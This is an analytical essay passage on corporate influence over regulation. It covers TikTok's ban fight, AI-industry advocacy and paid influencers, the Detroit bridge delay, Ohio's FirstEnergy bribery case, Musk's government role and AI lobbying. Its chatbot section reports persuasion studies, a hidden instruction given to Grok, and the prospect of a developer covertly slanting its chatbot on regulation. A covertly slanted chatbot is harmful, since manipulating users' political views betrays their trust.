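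TikTok tried something similar in March 2024, when a House committee was about to vote on a bill that would force its Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell the app or have it barred from American app stores. The bill named both companies, so it was clearly a single-actor rule. On the day of the vote, TikTok showed users a full-screen message urging them to call their representatives. Congressional offices received a flood of calls, many from teenagers. The committee approved the bill 50 to 0, the House passed it 352 to 65 six days later, and a version became law in April.

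The bill's sponsors said the calls showed that a company under a foreign government's influence could use its app to steer American politics, which was the danger they were worried about. The calls failed to stop the bill, but they may not have backfired. Although some members said the campaign had hardened their views, the bill already had support from both parties and the committee had held a classified briefing that day, so it might have passed just as easily without the calls. Uber's customers were mostly local voters complaining about longer waits, whereas many of TikTok's callers were too young to vote, and the bill's supporters could use the calls as evidence for their case.

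TikTok did better with the president. The Supreme Court upheld the law on 17 January 2025, and the app went offline for a few hours that weekend. When it came back, TikTok credited Donald Trump, who was about to take office, in a message to users. Trump then repeatedly ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the law. The law achieved much of its aim a year late, in January 2026, when TikTok's American business passed to a joint venture. The software company Oracle and the investment firms Silver Lake and MGX each hold 15 percent of the venture, and ByteDance keeps just under 20 percent.

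Public opinion makes it harder to claim capture here. According to the Pew Research Center, support for a ban fell from 50 percent of American adults in March 2023 to 32 percent in the summer of 2024. Most of that fall came before the calls to Congress. By the time Trump suspended the law, the company and a large part of the public wanted the same thing, though people who opposed a ban may not have wanted a president to set aside a statute.

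### Issue campaigns about AI

Leading the Future, the AI super PAC network that favours light regulation, has a non-profit arm called Build American AI, which advertises on issues instead of candidates. In November 2025 the non-profit began a $10 million campaign for a single national AI policy. Newsio (2025), citing CNBC, reports that the plan included 10,000 calls to lawmakers' offices in one week.

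A few months later Build American AI was promoting its list of more than 500,000 "grassroots" supporters. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* found that the group had spent between $500,000 and $600,000 on advertisements to collect sign-ups, or a little over a dollar a name. The list seems to consist mostly of real people, but it isn't clear what they thought they were supporting. One advertisement read "Congress must act now", which sounds like a call for regulation, while the group's website offered a template letter asking legislators to remove unnecessary regulations. The group hasn't set out what its national standard would contain.

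Such a list of supporters can still be useful. Stand With Crypto, a non-profit created by the crypto exchange Coinbase, collected supporters in the same way and graded politicians on their crypto policies. Transformer argues that this made the industry's demands look like those of ordinary "crypto voters", whom politicians found harder to dismiss than a few executives. By August 2026 Build American AI had about $50 million in cash, and Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026) reports that the group was about to advertise in favour of data centres in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin.

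Paid influencers are harder to trace. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), no federal rule requires them to disclose payments for political support, and only a few states have one. California passed such a law in 2023. Fortune (2026) reports that a federal bill from Senator Adam Schiff had not received a vote by August.

In Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* (November 2026), Philip Dowdell identified more than 80 influencers on X who had probably taken money to share articles about AI, usually without saying so. Many of the articles defended sales of Nvidia's chips to China or attacked Anthropic and OpenAI as "woke". Dowdell found the influencers through their links, which passed through a tracking address that appears to belong to Urban Legend, a marketing firm that pays influencers per click or sign-up. The links are good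 evidence that somebody paid, but much weaker evidence of who did, because a company can benefit from a campaign it knows nothing about. Only one post disclosed that it was an advertisement and named Build American AI. Urban Legend declined to comment. Model Republic also has a position of its own, since it belongs to the Midas Project, which campaigns for more scrutiny of AI companies.

Groups that want stricter rules pay for publicity too. The videos on the YouTube channel of ControlAI, a British non-profit that warns of human extinction, got about 8,000 views in total in 2025 and early 2026, while one paid collaboration with a popular creator got 1.6 million. *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) describes an eight-week fellowship that required experienced creators to devote 60 percent of their output to AI's effects on society.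 The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, has funded 30 media projects. *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign* (Hardin, 2026) announced advertising of up to $8 million in five states. Cardinal & Pine (2026) reported that $1.2 million of this went to North Carolina.

Under a fair disclosure test, people who see any side's message should be able to tell who paid for it, where the sponsor's money comes from and what the sponsor wants. Unlabelled influencer posts fail this test because they don't disclose who paid, whichever side they favour. ControlAI and Hank Green, whose science channel ran one of its sponsored videos, both acknowledge the payment. But someone watching a video by one of the fellows would have no reason to suspect a 60 percent quota unless the creator mentioned it.

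Build American AI puts its name on its advertisements but, like Public First Action on the other side, doesn't have to name its donors. Public First Action describes its opponents as "Big Tech", although Transformer notes that its only disclosed donor, Anthropic, was itself worth $380 billion. FLI's advertisement praises the hands that built America and asks for common-sense standards, but gives no hint that FLI has also organised a call to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Build American AI's national standard is similarly vague. FLI's approach also resembles the networks' election advertising, which Koltai found gave different audiences opposite messages about Trump.

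Knowing who funds a group doesn't always reveal who controls it. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, once gave FLI a large sum in crypto tokens. According to CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI’s Push on AI Safety*, Buterin now says that the gift doesn't imply agreement with FLI's political work, and fears that big campaigns on AI safety could lead to authoritarian outcomes. A chip company profits directly from a change in export rules, while most donors to FLI don't. This difference affects how much to discount each side's claims, but it doesn't entitle either to hide its funding. Anthropic could also gain commercially from rules that burden its rivals more than itself.

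### How well chatbots persuade

All these campaigns send people a fixed message, whereas a chatbot can answer their objections. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measured the difference in three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them, and then rated the statement again. The conversations covered 707 issues and lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

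The average conversation moved opinion by 9.4 points, while the television advertisements that Coppock, Hill and Vavreck tested moved opinions of presidential candidates by the equivalent of about 1 point. This comparison overstates the chatbots' advantage, because people hold firmer views on presidential candidates than on most policies. A better comparison comes from the chatbot study itself, where a conversation with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, was 41 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. A month later, between 36 and 42 percent of the conversation's effect remained.

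Hackenburg and colleagues then looked for what made some models more persuasive.

| Change | Extra shift in opinion (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| A newer version of GPT-4o, with different training after the initial stage | 3.5 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, compared with a basic instruction | 2.3 |
| Choosing replies that a second model predicted would persuade (open models) | 2.3 |
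| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Tailoring the argument to the individual | 0.4 |

The small effect of tailoring is surprising, given how much people worry about it. Models persuaded people mainly by making many checkable claims, and the more claims they made, the less accurate those claims were. Overall, 81 percent of claims were accurate. For the newer GPT-4o, the figure was 62 percent when it was told to concentrate on information and 78 percent under other instructions. The most persuasive combination of model and methods moved opinion by an estimated 15.9 points. In that combination, the AI made 22 claims per conversation, and about 30 percent of them were wrong.

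The errors don't seem to be why people were persuaded. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A company could therefore change minds using only true statements, by choosing which ones to include, and a rule against false statements wouldn't prevent this.

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested AI persuasion in elections with nearly 6,000 people in the United States, Canada and Poland. Each talked to a model that supported one of the two leading candidates. In the United States, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, opposing voters shifted by around 10 points. The study also found large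 effects on support for a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, as we'd expect if persuasion is easiest where voters know least. Again the models relied on facts and evidence, and in all three countries those supporting right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims.

Both studies measured attitudes, and participants in both were paying attention. Hackenburg and colleagues paid participants for at least two exchanges. Most stayed longer, but the researchers doubt that many people would choose to have a long political argument with a machine. In a real campaign, the other side could also use chatbots. These are good reasons to expect smaller effects outside the laboratory. However, the newest models in the British study date from early 2025, and much better ones are now available.

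### When the regulated firm runs the chatbot

Some of the questions people ask chatbots will be about laws that affect the company behind the chatbot. Someone who asks whether an AI safety bill is a good idea wants help and isn't expecting a campaign message. If the company used the answer to campaign, it wouldn't have to buy advertising time or find an audience, and the answer wouldn't appear in an advertising archive or a lobbying report. The user knows who made the chatbot but can't see whether the company has shaped the answer.

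An AI model's political slant can influence people who don't know about it. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2025), Fisher et al. had about 300 Americans discuss unfamiliar policies and a city budget with a model. For some participants, the model secretly leaned left or right, and both Democrats and Republicans moved towards its position. The sample was small and the topics were obscure, though many rules on AI developers are obscure too.

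The potential effect on a vote depends on how many people consult a chatbot. Suppose 10 million people vote on a measure that would bind an AI company, and 5 percent of them consult its chatbot. If 3 percent of those change sides, 15,000 votes switch and the margin moves by 0.3 percentage points. If half of all voters consult it, the margin moves by 3 points, which is more than the lead California's Proposition 42 had when the Associated Press declared that it had passed. A single chatbot's influence would be smaller if people consulted several from companies that disagree about regulation. It could be larger in a legislature, where a few overworked staff might use one model to summarise a bill.

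No public evidence shows that an AI developer has adjusted a chatbot to change users' views on regulation of the developer. The nearest case shows that it would be easy to do. In February 2025 users discovered that Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, had been instructed to ignore sources saying that Musk or Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, blamed an employee who had acted without approval, and the company removed the instruction. Users found it because Grok would reveal its written instructions, which would not include a preference trained into the model.

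Outsiders can still look for a slant by asking every major chatbot the same questions about many bills, including some that its maker opposes and some that affect only other industries. A model that is consistently harsher than its rivals on the bills its maker opposes, but not on the rest, would deserve investigation. That result wouldn't prove intent, since a model might pick up its maker's views from public statements in its training data. The test would also miss answers that the company varied from one user to another, or a slant that every developer shared because they all opposed the same law.

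## Three owners and the rules on their businesses

Studies that average over thousands of companies can miss what one determined owner does. Three American cases are unusually well documented. The Moroun family tried to keep a public bridge from competing with its private one, the utility FirstEnergy wanted a subsidy for two nuclear plants, and Elon Musk took a job in a government whose agencies regulated his companies. These cases can show what each owner got and how much of it would probably have happened anyway, but not how often such spending works, because all three are famous.

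### The Morouns and the Ambassador Bridge

The Moroun family has owned the Ambassador Bridge between Detroit and Windsor, Ontario, since 1979. For nearly a century it was the only route for large trucks crossing at Detroit, according to PBS's *Traffic to start flowing across new bridge between Canada and U.S*. ClickOnDetroit's *Gordie Howe bridge toll prices* (2026) lists the Ambassador's tolls as $10 for a car and $15 to $20 per axle for a truck. If a typical truck has five axles, the bridge's traffic in October 2025 would have brought in $16 million to $20 million at those prices. This income was at risk if governments were allowed to build a second bridge.

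For years the family needed only a few allies in the Michigan Senate to block a public bridge. Mike Bishop, the majority leader from 2007 to 2010, refused to allow a vote on one, Metro Times reports, and the Morouns later gave $36,700 to his campaigns for Congress. In 2011 a new Republican governor, Rick Snyder, backed a bill for a bridge that Canada would pay for, but a Senate committee killed it. Graham's *Bridging the border* reports that the existing bridge's owners had given the state Republican Party $100,000 about three weeks earlier. The family gave at least $775,000 over two election cycles. Its company spent almost $10 million on television advertisements in 2011 and 2012, while supporters of the new bridge spent about $270,000.

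Snyder's lieutenant governor, Brian Calley, told Graham that some legislators were loyal to the Morouns and others were "very afraid" of them. In a small media market, Calley said, it would be easy to set up a group to attack a state legislator. Dal Bó and Di Tella modelled this kind of threat, but Calley was an opponent of the Morouns in this fight. The legislators said they wanted more information. Some also feared the Tea Party, a conservative movement that had taken up the company's cause and could hurt them in a primary. The company's spokesman said that its donations weren't large and that Canada had offered Michigan $550 million in exchange for favourable legislation. Canada's money was for a public road project, though, not for politicians' campaigns.

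The block failed because Snyder bypassed the legislature and signed an agreement with Canada himself in June 2012. The company then turned to voters with Proposal 6, a measure on that November's ballot that would have amended the state constitution to require a statewide vote before Michigan built or financed a new international bridge. Representative Debbie Dingell says the family spent more than $30 million on it (Solis, 2026, *Trump seeks cut of Gordie Howe bridge tolls*). The company said in one advertisement that the bridge would cost Michigan taxpayers $100 million a year, although Canada had agreed to pay for it. About 59 percent of voters rejected the proposal.

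Like PG&E in California, the Morouns asked voters to change a constitution mainly for one company's benefit. A Republican governor opposed them with the popular argument of a free bridge, and business groups and unions backed him. Canada began building the Gordie Howe International Bridge in 2018. That year the company ran a commercial meant to persuade President Trump to stop the project. He did nothing, and in 2019 he signed a spending bill with $15 million for the bridge's inspection equipment, according to ProPublica.

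### The delay in 2026

By early 2026 the new bridge was almost ready. In January Matthew Moroun, who now runs the family business, gave $1 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports Trump. CBS News' *Detroit bridge owner donates $1 million to MAGA PAC* confirmed the gift from federal election records. On 9 February he met the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, who then spoke to Trump by phone. Hours later Trump announced that he would not let the bridge open until Canada had "fully compensated" the United States. The New York Times first reported this sequence. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Bridge Threat Came After Lutnick Met Rival Crossing Owner* (2026) also cites two people familiar with the matter who said the threat followed the meeting.

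Officials went ahead with plans to open the bridge to traffic on 15 June. Mauger and Burke report in *Gordie Howe bridge opening scuttled after Trump officials pushed back* that Lutnick and the ambassador to Canada, Pete Hoekstra, objected privately, and that the Canadian bridge authority called off the ceremony the day before it was due. According to rdnewsNOW's *Lutnick leading charge on Gordie Howe Bridge ahead of delay* (2026), a White House official told the Canadian Press that Lutnick had led the administration's work on the bridge since earlier that year. The two governments reached a deal in July, and the bridge opened on the 27th.

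The gift, the meeting, the threat and the postponement are well documented, but what Moroun and Lutnick said to each other is not. No public evidence shows that either of them mentioned the gift or that it affected Trump's decision. Moroun did not respond to reporters. House Oversight Democrats (2026) asked him to hand over his communications with the administration by 4 March, but the minority party can't issue subpoenas. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027 and could then subpoena the documents.

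Moroun's arguments probably reached the president. Trump's post came within hours of the meeting, and ProPublica found that it echoed claims from the company's 2018 commercial. The White House also told the Detroit News that a bridge already existed and that "an American family" owned it. It is much harder to tell whether the $1 million mattered. By the House Democrats' count, Moroun had already given more than $605,000 to Trump and the Republican Party since 2019. As the owner of one of the country's busiest border crossings, he might also have gotten a meeting with the commerce secretary without donating, though the experiment with congressional offices suggests that donors get better access.

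Trump also had his own reasons to pick this fight. He was in a trade war with Canada, and his administration variously said it wanted trade concessions, a share of the tolls and better treatment from Canada. The 2018 commercial is a rough comparison, because the owner made much the same case to the same president and failed. But by 2026 Trump had become far more hostile to Canada, and Moroun had become a bigger donor and gained a private hearing. Any of these changes could explain the different outcome.

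### What the delay was worth

The traffic counts in *Gordie Howe International Bridge becomes most popular border crossing* (Kentner, 2026) can be used to estimate what the Ambassador Bridge gained from the Gordie Howe bridge opening later. The Blue Water Bridge is a public crossing farther north.

| Crossing | October 2025 | October 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambassador, cars | 319,794 | 177,285 | −142,509 |
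| Ambassador, trucks | 167,101 | 139,857 | −27,244 |
| Blue Water, trucks | 187,458 | 125,639 | −61,819 |
| Gordie Howe, cars | not open | 244,604 | +244,604 |
| Gordie Howe, trucks | not open | 95,299 | +95,299 |

At $10 for a car and $75 to $100 for a five-axle truck, the Ambassador's lost traffic is worth $3.5 million to $4.1 million a month in tolls. The six weeks from 15 June to 27 July were worth about $5 million. That estimate is probably too high, because a new bridge takes time to attract drivers and some cars pay less than $10. But a bridge costs about as much to run half empty as full, so most of the lost tolls would have been profit.

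If the $1 million gift was meant to buy a six-week delay, it had to raise the chance of that delay by about 20 percentage points to pay for itself. But in January nobody knew how long a delay might last. Keeping the bridge closed until Trump left office in January 2029 would have been worth roughly $110 million to $130 million, so raising the chance of that by one percentage point would have repaid the gift. The 2012 campaign also looks less foolish by this arithmetic, because at 2026 prices, keeping a competitor away for about eight months would have repaid the $30 million, though tolls were lower in 2012.

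The new bridge took more than twice as many trucks from the Blue Water Bridge as from the Ambassador. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump tried to block Canada’s bridge to Detroit from opening* (2026), a syndicated New York Times article, reports that higher tolls at the Ambassador had led many truckers to drive about 100 miles north to the Blue Water. Because of the delay, some presumably kept making that detour for six more weeks. The extra fuel and time they spent were part of the delay's harm to the public, although none of the fuel money went to the Morouns.

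The deal may be worth more to the family than the delay. Under Gordie Howe International Bridge's *Proposed Agreement in Principle*, Canada will for 15 years pay half of the bridge's net revenue into a fund controlled by the US government. During that time, the bridge authority must ask for American consent before cutting its tolls below the average of comparable crossings in the region. The agreement doesn't name the Ambassador Bridge, but the clause protects it from a price war. Competition had already started to lower prices. Before the new bridge opened with an announced car toll of $5.75, the Ambassador halved its toll for drivers who paid in advance, as CBS News' *Ambassador Bridge cuts pre-paid tolls in half for passenger vehicles* reports.

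The clause also has an innocent explanation, since a government that receives half the net revenue has its own reason to keep tolls up. It would help to know who first proposed the clause and whether Moroun had asked for it.

It's also debatable whether the American public lost. In *Chairwoman McClain Helps Secure Better Deal to Open Gordie Howe International Bridge*, Rep. Lisa McClain's office presents the outcome as a bad deal turned into an economic opportunity. The United States did get money that the 2012 agreement hadn't promised, though it may not be much. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, expects the bridge's net revenue to be "negative to modest" in the first few years, according to Transport Topics' *U.S. to receive 50% of Gordie Howe bridge profit*. American companies also had to wait longer for a faster crossing and may pay higher tolls. Capture is a plausible reading of these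 events, but the public evidence doesn't establish it.

### FirstEnergy and House Bill 6

In Ohio, prosecutors proved that the money came with an agreement. A FirstEnergy subsidiary that owned two money-losing nuclear plants went bankrupt in 2018. By then, the state legislature had failed to pass several bills to rescue the plants. Starting in 2017, FirstEnergy and its affiliates paid about $60 million to Generation Now, a 501(c)(4) group that Larry Householder, a Republican state representative, secretly controlled.

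Generation Now helped elect candidates who would support Householder for speaker of the Ohio House, and he won the post in January 2019 by 52 votes to 46. House Bill 6 became law that July. It added a charge to Ohioans' electricity bills to fund a rescue worth about $1.3 billion, most of it for the two nuclear plants. It also guaranteed FirstEnergy's revenue from its customers even if they used less power, subsidised two old coal plants and weakened the state's rules on renewable energy. The rescue was worth about $22 for every dollar paid to Generation Now, so the spending would have been worthwhile financially if it raised the law's chance of passing by just five percentage points.

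Opponents needed about 266,000 valid signatures by October 2019 to put the law to a referendum. The campaign to stop them cost about $38 million, well over half of everything FirstEnergy paid. Its advertisements warned that the Chinese government was trying to take over Ohio's power grid. It hired signature-gathering companies so that opponents couldn't use them, and sent people to follow and interrupt petitioners. Matt Borges, a lobbyist and former chairman of the state Republican Party, paid $15,000 to a man working on the petition for inside information. The opponents didn't collect enough signatures, so the law never went to a statewide vote. The amount spent to keep it off the ballot suggests that FirstEnergy doubted voters would support it.

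The FBI arrested Householder in July 2020. A year later FirstEnergy admitted that it had paid him through Generation Now in return for official action, and agreed to a $230 million penalty. In 2023 a federal jury convicted Householder and Borges of racketeering conspiracy, and a judge sentenced Householder to 20 years in prison and Borges to five. A federal appeals court upheld the convictions in May 2025. In April 2026 the Supreme Court left Householder's conviction in place, as Tony Wen noted in an Ohio Democratic Party press release, *Jon Husted Remains at Center of Largest Bribery Scandal in Ohio History* (2026).

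Ohio is still prosecuting FirstEnergy's former chief executive, Chuck Jones, and a former senior vice president, Michael Dowling. The jury at their trial deadlocked in March 2026, according to Brown (2026) in *Former FirstEnergy executives indicted again on public corruption charges after mistrial*. A grand jury indicted them again in June. Law360's *Ex-FirstEnergy Execs Face New Bribery Charges After Mistrial* reports that they are now charged with bribing a utility regulator to secure the $1.3 billion rescue. Both men have denied wrongdoing. FirstEnergy had earlier admitted paying $4.3 million to Sam Randazzo shortly before he became chairman of Ohio's utilities commission. Randazzo denied the charges against him and died in 2024 before trial.

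### Where a contribution becomes a bribe

Householder's lawyers argued that FirstEnergy had made lawful political contributions to a politician who already supported nuclear power. The Supreme Court had ruled in *McCormick v. United States* (1991) that an official who accepts a campaign contribution commits extortion only if he takes it in return for an explicit promise to perform, or not perform, an official act. Without that requirement, prosecutors could charge almost any politician who accepts money from supporters and then helps them.

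Jurors may infer an explicit promise from what people did, even if no one wrote it down or stated it plainly. In Householder's case, they heard about private dinners and a trip on the company's jet, followed by quarterly payments of $250,000. They also heard about messages and recordings in which his associates discussed the money and the law together. The appeals court found this evidence sufficient.

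The legal test therefore depends on whether there was a deal, not on the payment's size, its secrecy or whether it changed the result. FirstEnergy could have given the same $60 million to the same group, hoping that a grateful speaker would help, and broken no bribery law as long as nobody made a deal. Secrecy helped prosecutors mainly as evidence that those involved knew there was a deal. In *Snyder v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court also held that the main federal bribery law for state and local officials doesn't cover a reward given after the act unless the two sides agreed to it beforehand.

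FirstEnergy's money probably changed the law in Ohio, because earlier rescue bills had failed under other speakers and the money helped make Householder speaker. His crime alone doesn't show this, since a speaker who takes money for a bill commits a crime even if he would have pushed it just as hard anyway. Some subsidy might have passed without him, because the nuclear plants employed many people and produced power without carbon emissions. New York and New Jersey had decided to subsidise nuclear plants for similar reasons. Ohio seems less likely to have added the revenue guarantee for FirstEnergy without the money.

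In March 2021, after the arrests, legislators repealed the nuclear subsidy and the revenue guarantee. A court had already stopped the nuclear charge before customers paid any of it. The plants stayed open anyway, which is evidence that the public didn't need to pay for the rescue, though higher power prices and a federal tax credit passed in 2022 helped the plants. Customers kept paying the law's coal subsidy until 2025. In November 2025 the utilities commission ordered FirstEnergy's Ohio companies to pay about $250 million in refunds and penalties.

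### Elon Musk in government

Musk's interests were much more spread out. The Federal Aviation Administration licenses launches by his rocket company, SpaceX, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigates crashes involving Tesla's driver-assistance systems. Musk spent about $290 million on the 2024 elections, most of it through his own super PAC to support Trump. From January to May 2025 he was a leading figure in the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House initiative that cut staff and spending at many agencies, including some that oversaw his companies.

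In April 2025 Democratic staff on a Senate investigations subcommittee counted 65 actual or potential enforcement matters against Musk's companies at 11 agencies and estimated the companies' potential liability at $2.37 billion or more. That figure comes from political opponents and includes penalties that no agency had formally sought, so the real sum at risk was probably much smaller, and the outcomes of specific cases are more informative.

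| Matter | What happened under Trump |
|---|---|
| Justice Department lawsuit accusing SpaceX of refusing to hire refugees and asylum seekers | The department moved to drop it in February 2025 |
| Federal rule to supervise large payment apps, while Musk's company X was planning one | Congress overturned it, and Trump signed the repeal in May 2025 |
| Securities and Exchange Commission lawsuit accusing Musk of disclosing his Twitter shares late | The commission was still pursuing it in late 2025 |
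| NHTSA's investigations of Tesla's driver-assistance systems | They continued, and the agency opened a large new one in October 2025 |

Musk didn't get general immunity. The two matters that went his way also have other explanations. The Trump administration had little interest in suing any employer on behalf of refugees. Republicans wanted to weaken the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which wrote the payments rule, long before Musk joined them. Apple, Google and PayPal also gained from the rule's repeal.

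Influence would be harder to see in an investigation that never began. NHTSA lost some of its few specialists in automated driving during the staff cuts of early 2025. Losing them means fewer or slower inquiries, but Tesla's competitors benefit from that too, and DOGE also cut staff at agencies that had nothing to do with Musk. A researcher could check whether inquiries into his companies slowed more than those into similar companies at the same agencies.

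Musk said in February 2025 that he had never asked Trump for anything and would step aside if a conflict of interest arose. Even if this was true, officials who were afraid of losing their jobs could work out for themselves which companies to leave alone. The White House also left it to Musk to decide when he had a conflict, so outsiders had no good way to check.

The alliance broke down within months. After leaving the government, Musk attacked Trump's budget bill, and Trump threatened to cancel the federal contracts of Musk's companies. Trump signed the bill in July 2025. It ended the $7,500 tax credit for buyers of new electric cars and abolished fines for carmakers that missed fuel-economy standards. Those fines had been one reason for other carmakers to buy credits from Tesla, which earned about $2.8 billion in 2024 from selling regulatory credits of all kinds. Musk was the largest known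 political donor of 2024, but he couldn't protect two of the policies that mattered most to Tesla. A quiet favour for one company might have been easier to get, because these policies applied to a whole industry and many Republicans had opposed them for years.

### The Wisconsin court race

In January 2025 Tesla sued Wisconsin over a law that stops carmakers from owning dealerships there. The case could reach the state's Supreme Court, which had a liberal majority of one seat and a vacancy that voters would fill on 1 April. Musk and groups he funded spent more than $20 million supporting the conservative candidate, Brad Schimel. At a rally two days before the vote, Musk handed $1 million cheques to two voters. The liberal candidate, Susan Crawford, won by about 10 percentage points.

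Musk said he cared about the race because the court might redraw the state's congressional districts. The lawsuit alone probably doesn't explain what he spent. If Tesla-owned dealerships sold an extra 2,000 cars a year in Wisconsin at a profit of $5,000 each, Tesla would make an extra $100 million over ten years. To pay for itself, the $20 million would have had to raise Tesla's chance of winning the case by 20 percentage points, even though Schimel might lose the race and the court might rule for the dealers even if he won. Control of Congress is a more convincing motive for someone who had just spent $290 million on national politics.

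The previous race for a seat on the court suggests that Musk's money did not backfire, although Crawford's supporters made him their main target and many people concluded that it had. The liberal candidate won that race, in 2023, by 11 points without Musk's involvement. Crawford also had tens of millions of dollars behind her, some of it from billionaires, so the two sides' spending may largely have cancelled out.

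In May 2025 Musk said he would do "a lot less" political spending. He announced a new party in July, but it came to nothing, and by the end of the year he was giving to Republican groups again. In January 2026 he gave $10 million to support Nate Morris, a candidate in Kentucky's Republican primary for the Senate. He evidently still thought political spending could be worthwhile, despite his losses in 2025.

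### Officials and voters, blocks and changes

It's easier to compare the owners' separate attempts than the owners themselves, because each of them tried more than one approach.

| Attempt | Aim | Who decided | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan bridge bill, 2011 | Block | A Senate committee | Blocked, but the governor went around it |
| Michigan's Proposal 6, 2012 | Change | Voters | Lost |
| Ohio's House Bill 6, 2019 | Change | Legislators | Won, then mostly repealed |
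| Ohio referendum, 2019 | Block | Petition signers, then voters | Never reached the ballot |
| Wisconsin court race, 2025 | Change | Voters | Lost |
| Detroit bridge opening, 2026 | Block | The president | Six-week delay and a limit on toll cuts |

The owners lost both times that voters decided. Each time, the main spender was well known and easy to campaign against. The owners did better with officials, and each time they succeeded, one person had unusual power over the outcome. A committee chairman could hold up the bridge bill, a speaker could bring House Bill 6 to a vote, and a president could keep a finished bridge closed.

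Two of the blocks worked more or less as research on lobbying would predict, since defenders of the status quo have an advantage. But a block has to be kept up, and the Morouns, who had to win again with each new governor and president, eventually lost. The fight may still have been profitable, because every extra month without a competitor brought in more tolls. House Bill 6 shows that an owner can also push a change through every stage of a legislature, though FirstEnergy needed a new speaker and had to spend $60 million and break the law to do it.

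All three cases fit Culpepper's argument that business does best in quiet politics. Secrecy helped FirstEnergy and Moroun while it lasted. Ohioans who saw the advertisements about China couldn't find out that FirstEnergy was paying for them, and most of the law was undone once they knew. In Michigan the public learned about Moroun's $1 million gift only after Trump had made his threat, because super PACs report their donors some time after receiving the money. Musk's election spending was highly visible, but decisions to drop or delay an investigation attract little attention even when agencies announce them.

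But the comparison probably makes secrecy look riskier than it is. House Bill 6 is well known because the FBI had recordings and wiretaps. If FirstEnergy and Householder had been more careful, the law would look in the records like an ordinary subsidy for two struggling power stations, and a researcher looking for examples of capture would have no particular reason to choose it.

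## AI developers and the laws written for them

No American state law on frontier AI names OpenAI or Anthropic. The main ones use thresholds instead, as did Maryland's health care law, which burdened only Walmart. California's SB 53 applies to companies that have used more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model, and its heaviest duties apply only to those that also have over $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act uses the same revenue figure. These tests probably cover only OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and perhaps two or three others.

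A group this small behaves more like Olson's lone firm than like an industry. In the earlier example, a $1 million campaign cuts the chances of a $200 million rule by two percentage points. If six firms shared the rule's cost equally, the campaign would be worth about $667,000 to each. None would pay for it alone, but any two could split the $1 million and each gain more than it spent. A firm that bore more than a quarter of the rule's cost would pay for the whole campaign itself.

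The same companies have most of the expertise. An official who wants to know whether a new model could help someone build a weapon usually needs the cooperation of the company that made it. Unlike a single firm, though, the developers disagree about regulation, so some of them spend money opposing what others support.

The thresholds make sense because few others can afford to train such models. But a compute threshold becomes outdated as developers get more ability out of the same amount of computing. A law can then miss a dangerous model even if nobody lobbied for an exemption.

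### What the companies spend on lobbying

The second quarter of 2026 is the latest with a separate figure for each of the main companies. The table uses *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026), an analysis by Issue One, a group that campaigns against the influence of money in politics.

| Company | Federal lobbying, April–June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Meta | nearly $6m |
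| Alphabet (Google's parent) | $5.3m |
| Anthropic | $1.97m |
| Nvidia | $1.25m |
| OpenAI | $1.2m |

Meta spent another $5.9 million on lobbying in the third quarter, the most of any big technology company (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, from the watchdog Project On Government Oversight (POGO), puts combined spending by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million for that quarter, 23 percent more than in the second. That implies about $6.1 million for the second quarter, but Issue One's figures for the three companies add up to $4.4 million, so the two counts can't be combined. Counts for Google also differ, with *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) reporting $3.57 million for the second quarter, well below Issue One's figure for Alphabet.

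All the counts show that AI developers started lobbying late and are catching up. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) reported that Anthropic spent $1.6 million and OpenAI $1 million in the first quarter of 2026, both records at the time. By the end of June, Anthropic had spent more than in all of 2025. Meta is still far ahead. It spent $26.29 million in 2025, more than any other company in any industry, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. Much of Meta's and Alphabet's spending is on subjects other than AI, such as children's safety online. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*, which tries to count only AI-related work, found that Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for it in 2025.

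These sums are small for the companies. Anthropic's $1.97 million was about $5 for every million dollars of the $380 billion the company was worth early in the year. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia have spent about $37 million on federal lobbying since the start of 2024. AI companies and their leaders have put far more into elections, over $180 million by the Campaign Legal Center's count.

The totals also don't show what the companies asked for. Some of the money supports regulation, so Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the non-profit Alliance for Secure AI Action, exaggerated when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". Anthropic's lobbyists worked on export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards in the second quarter, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026), and Anthropic helps to fund Public First, which wants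 stronger safeguards. This doesn't show that the rules Anthropic prefers would serve the public.

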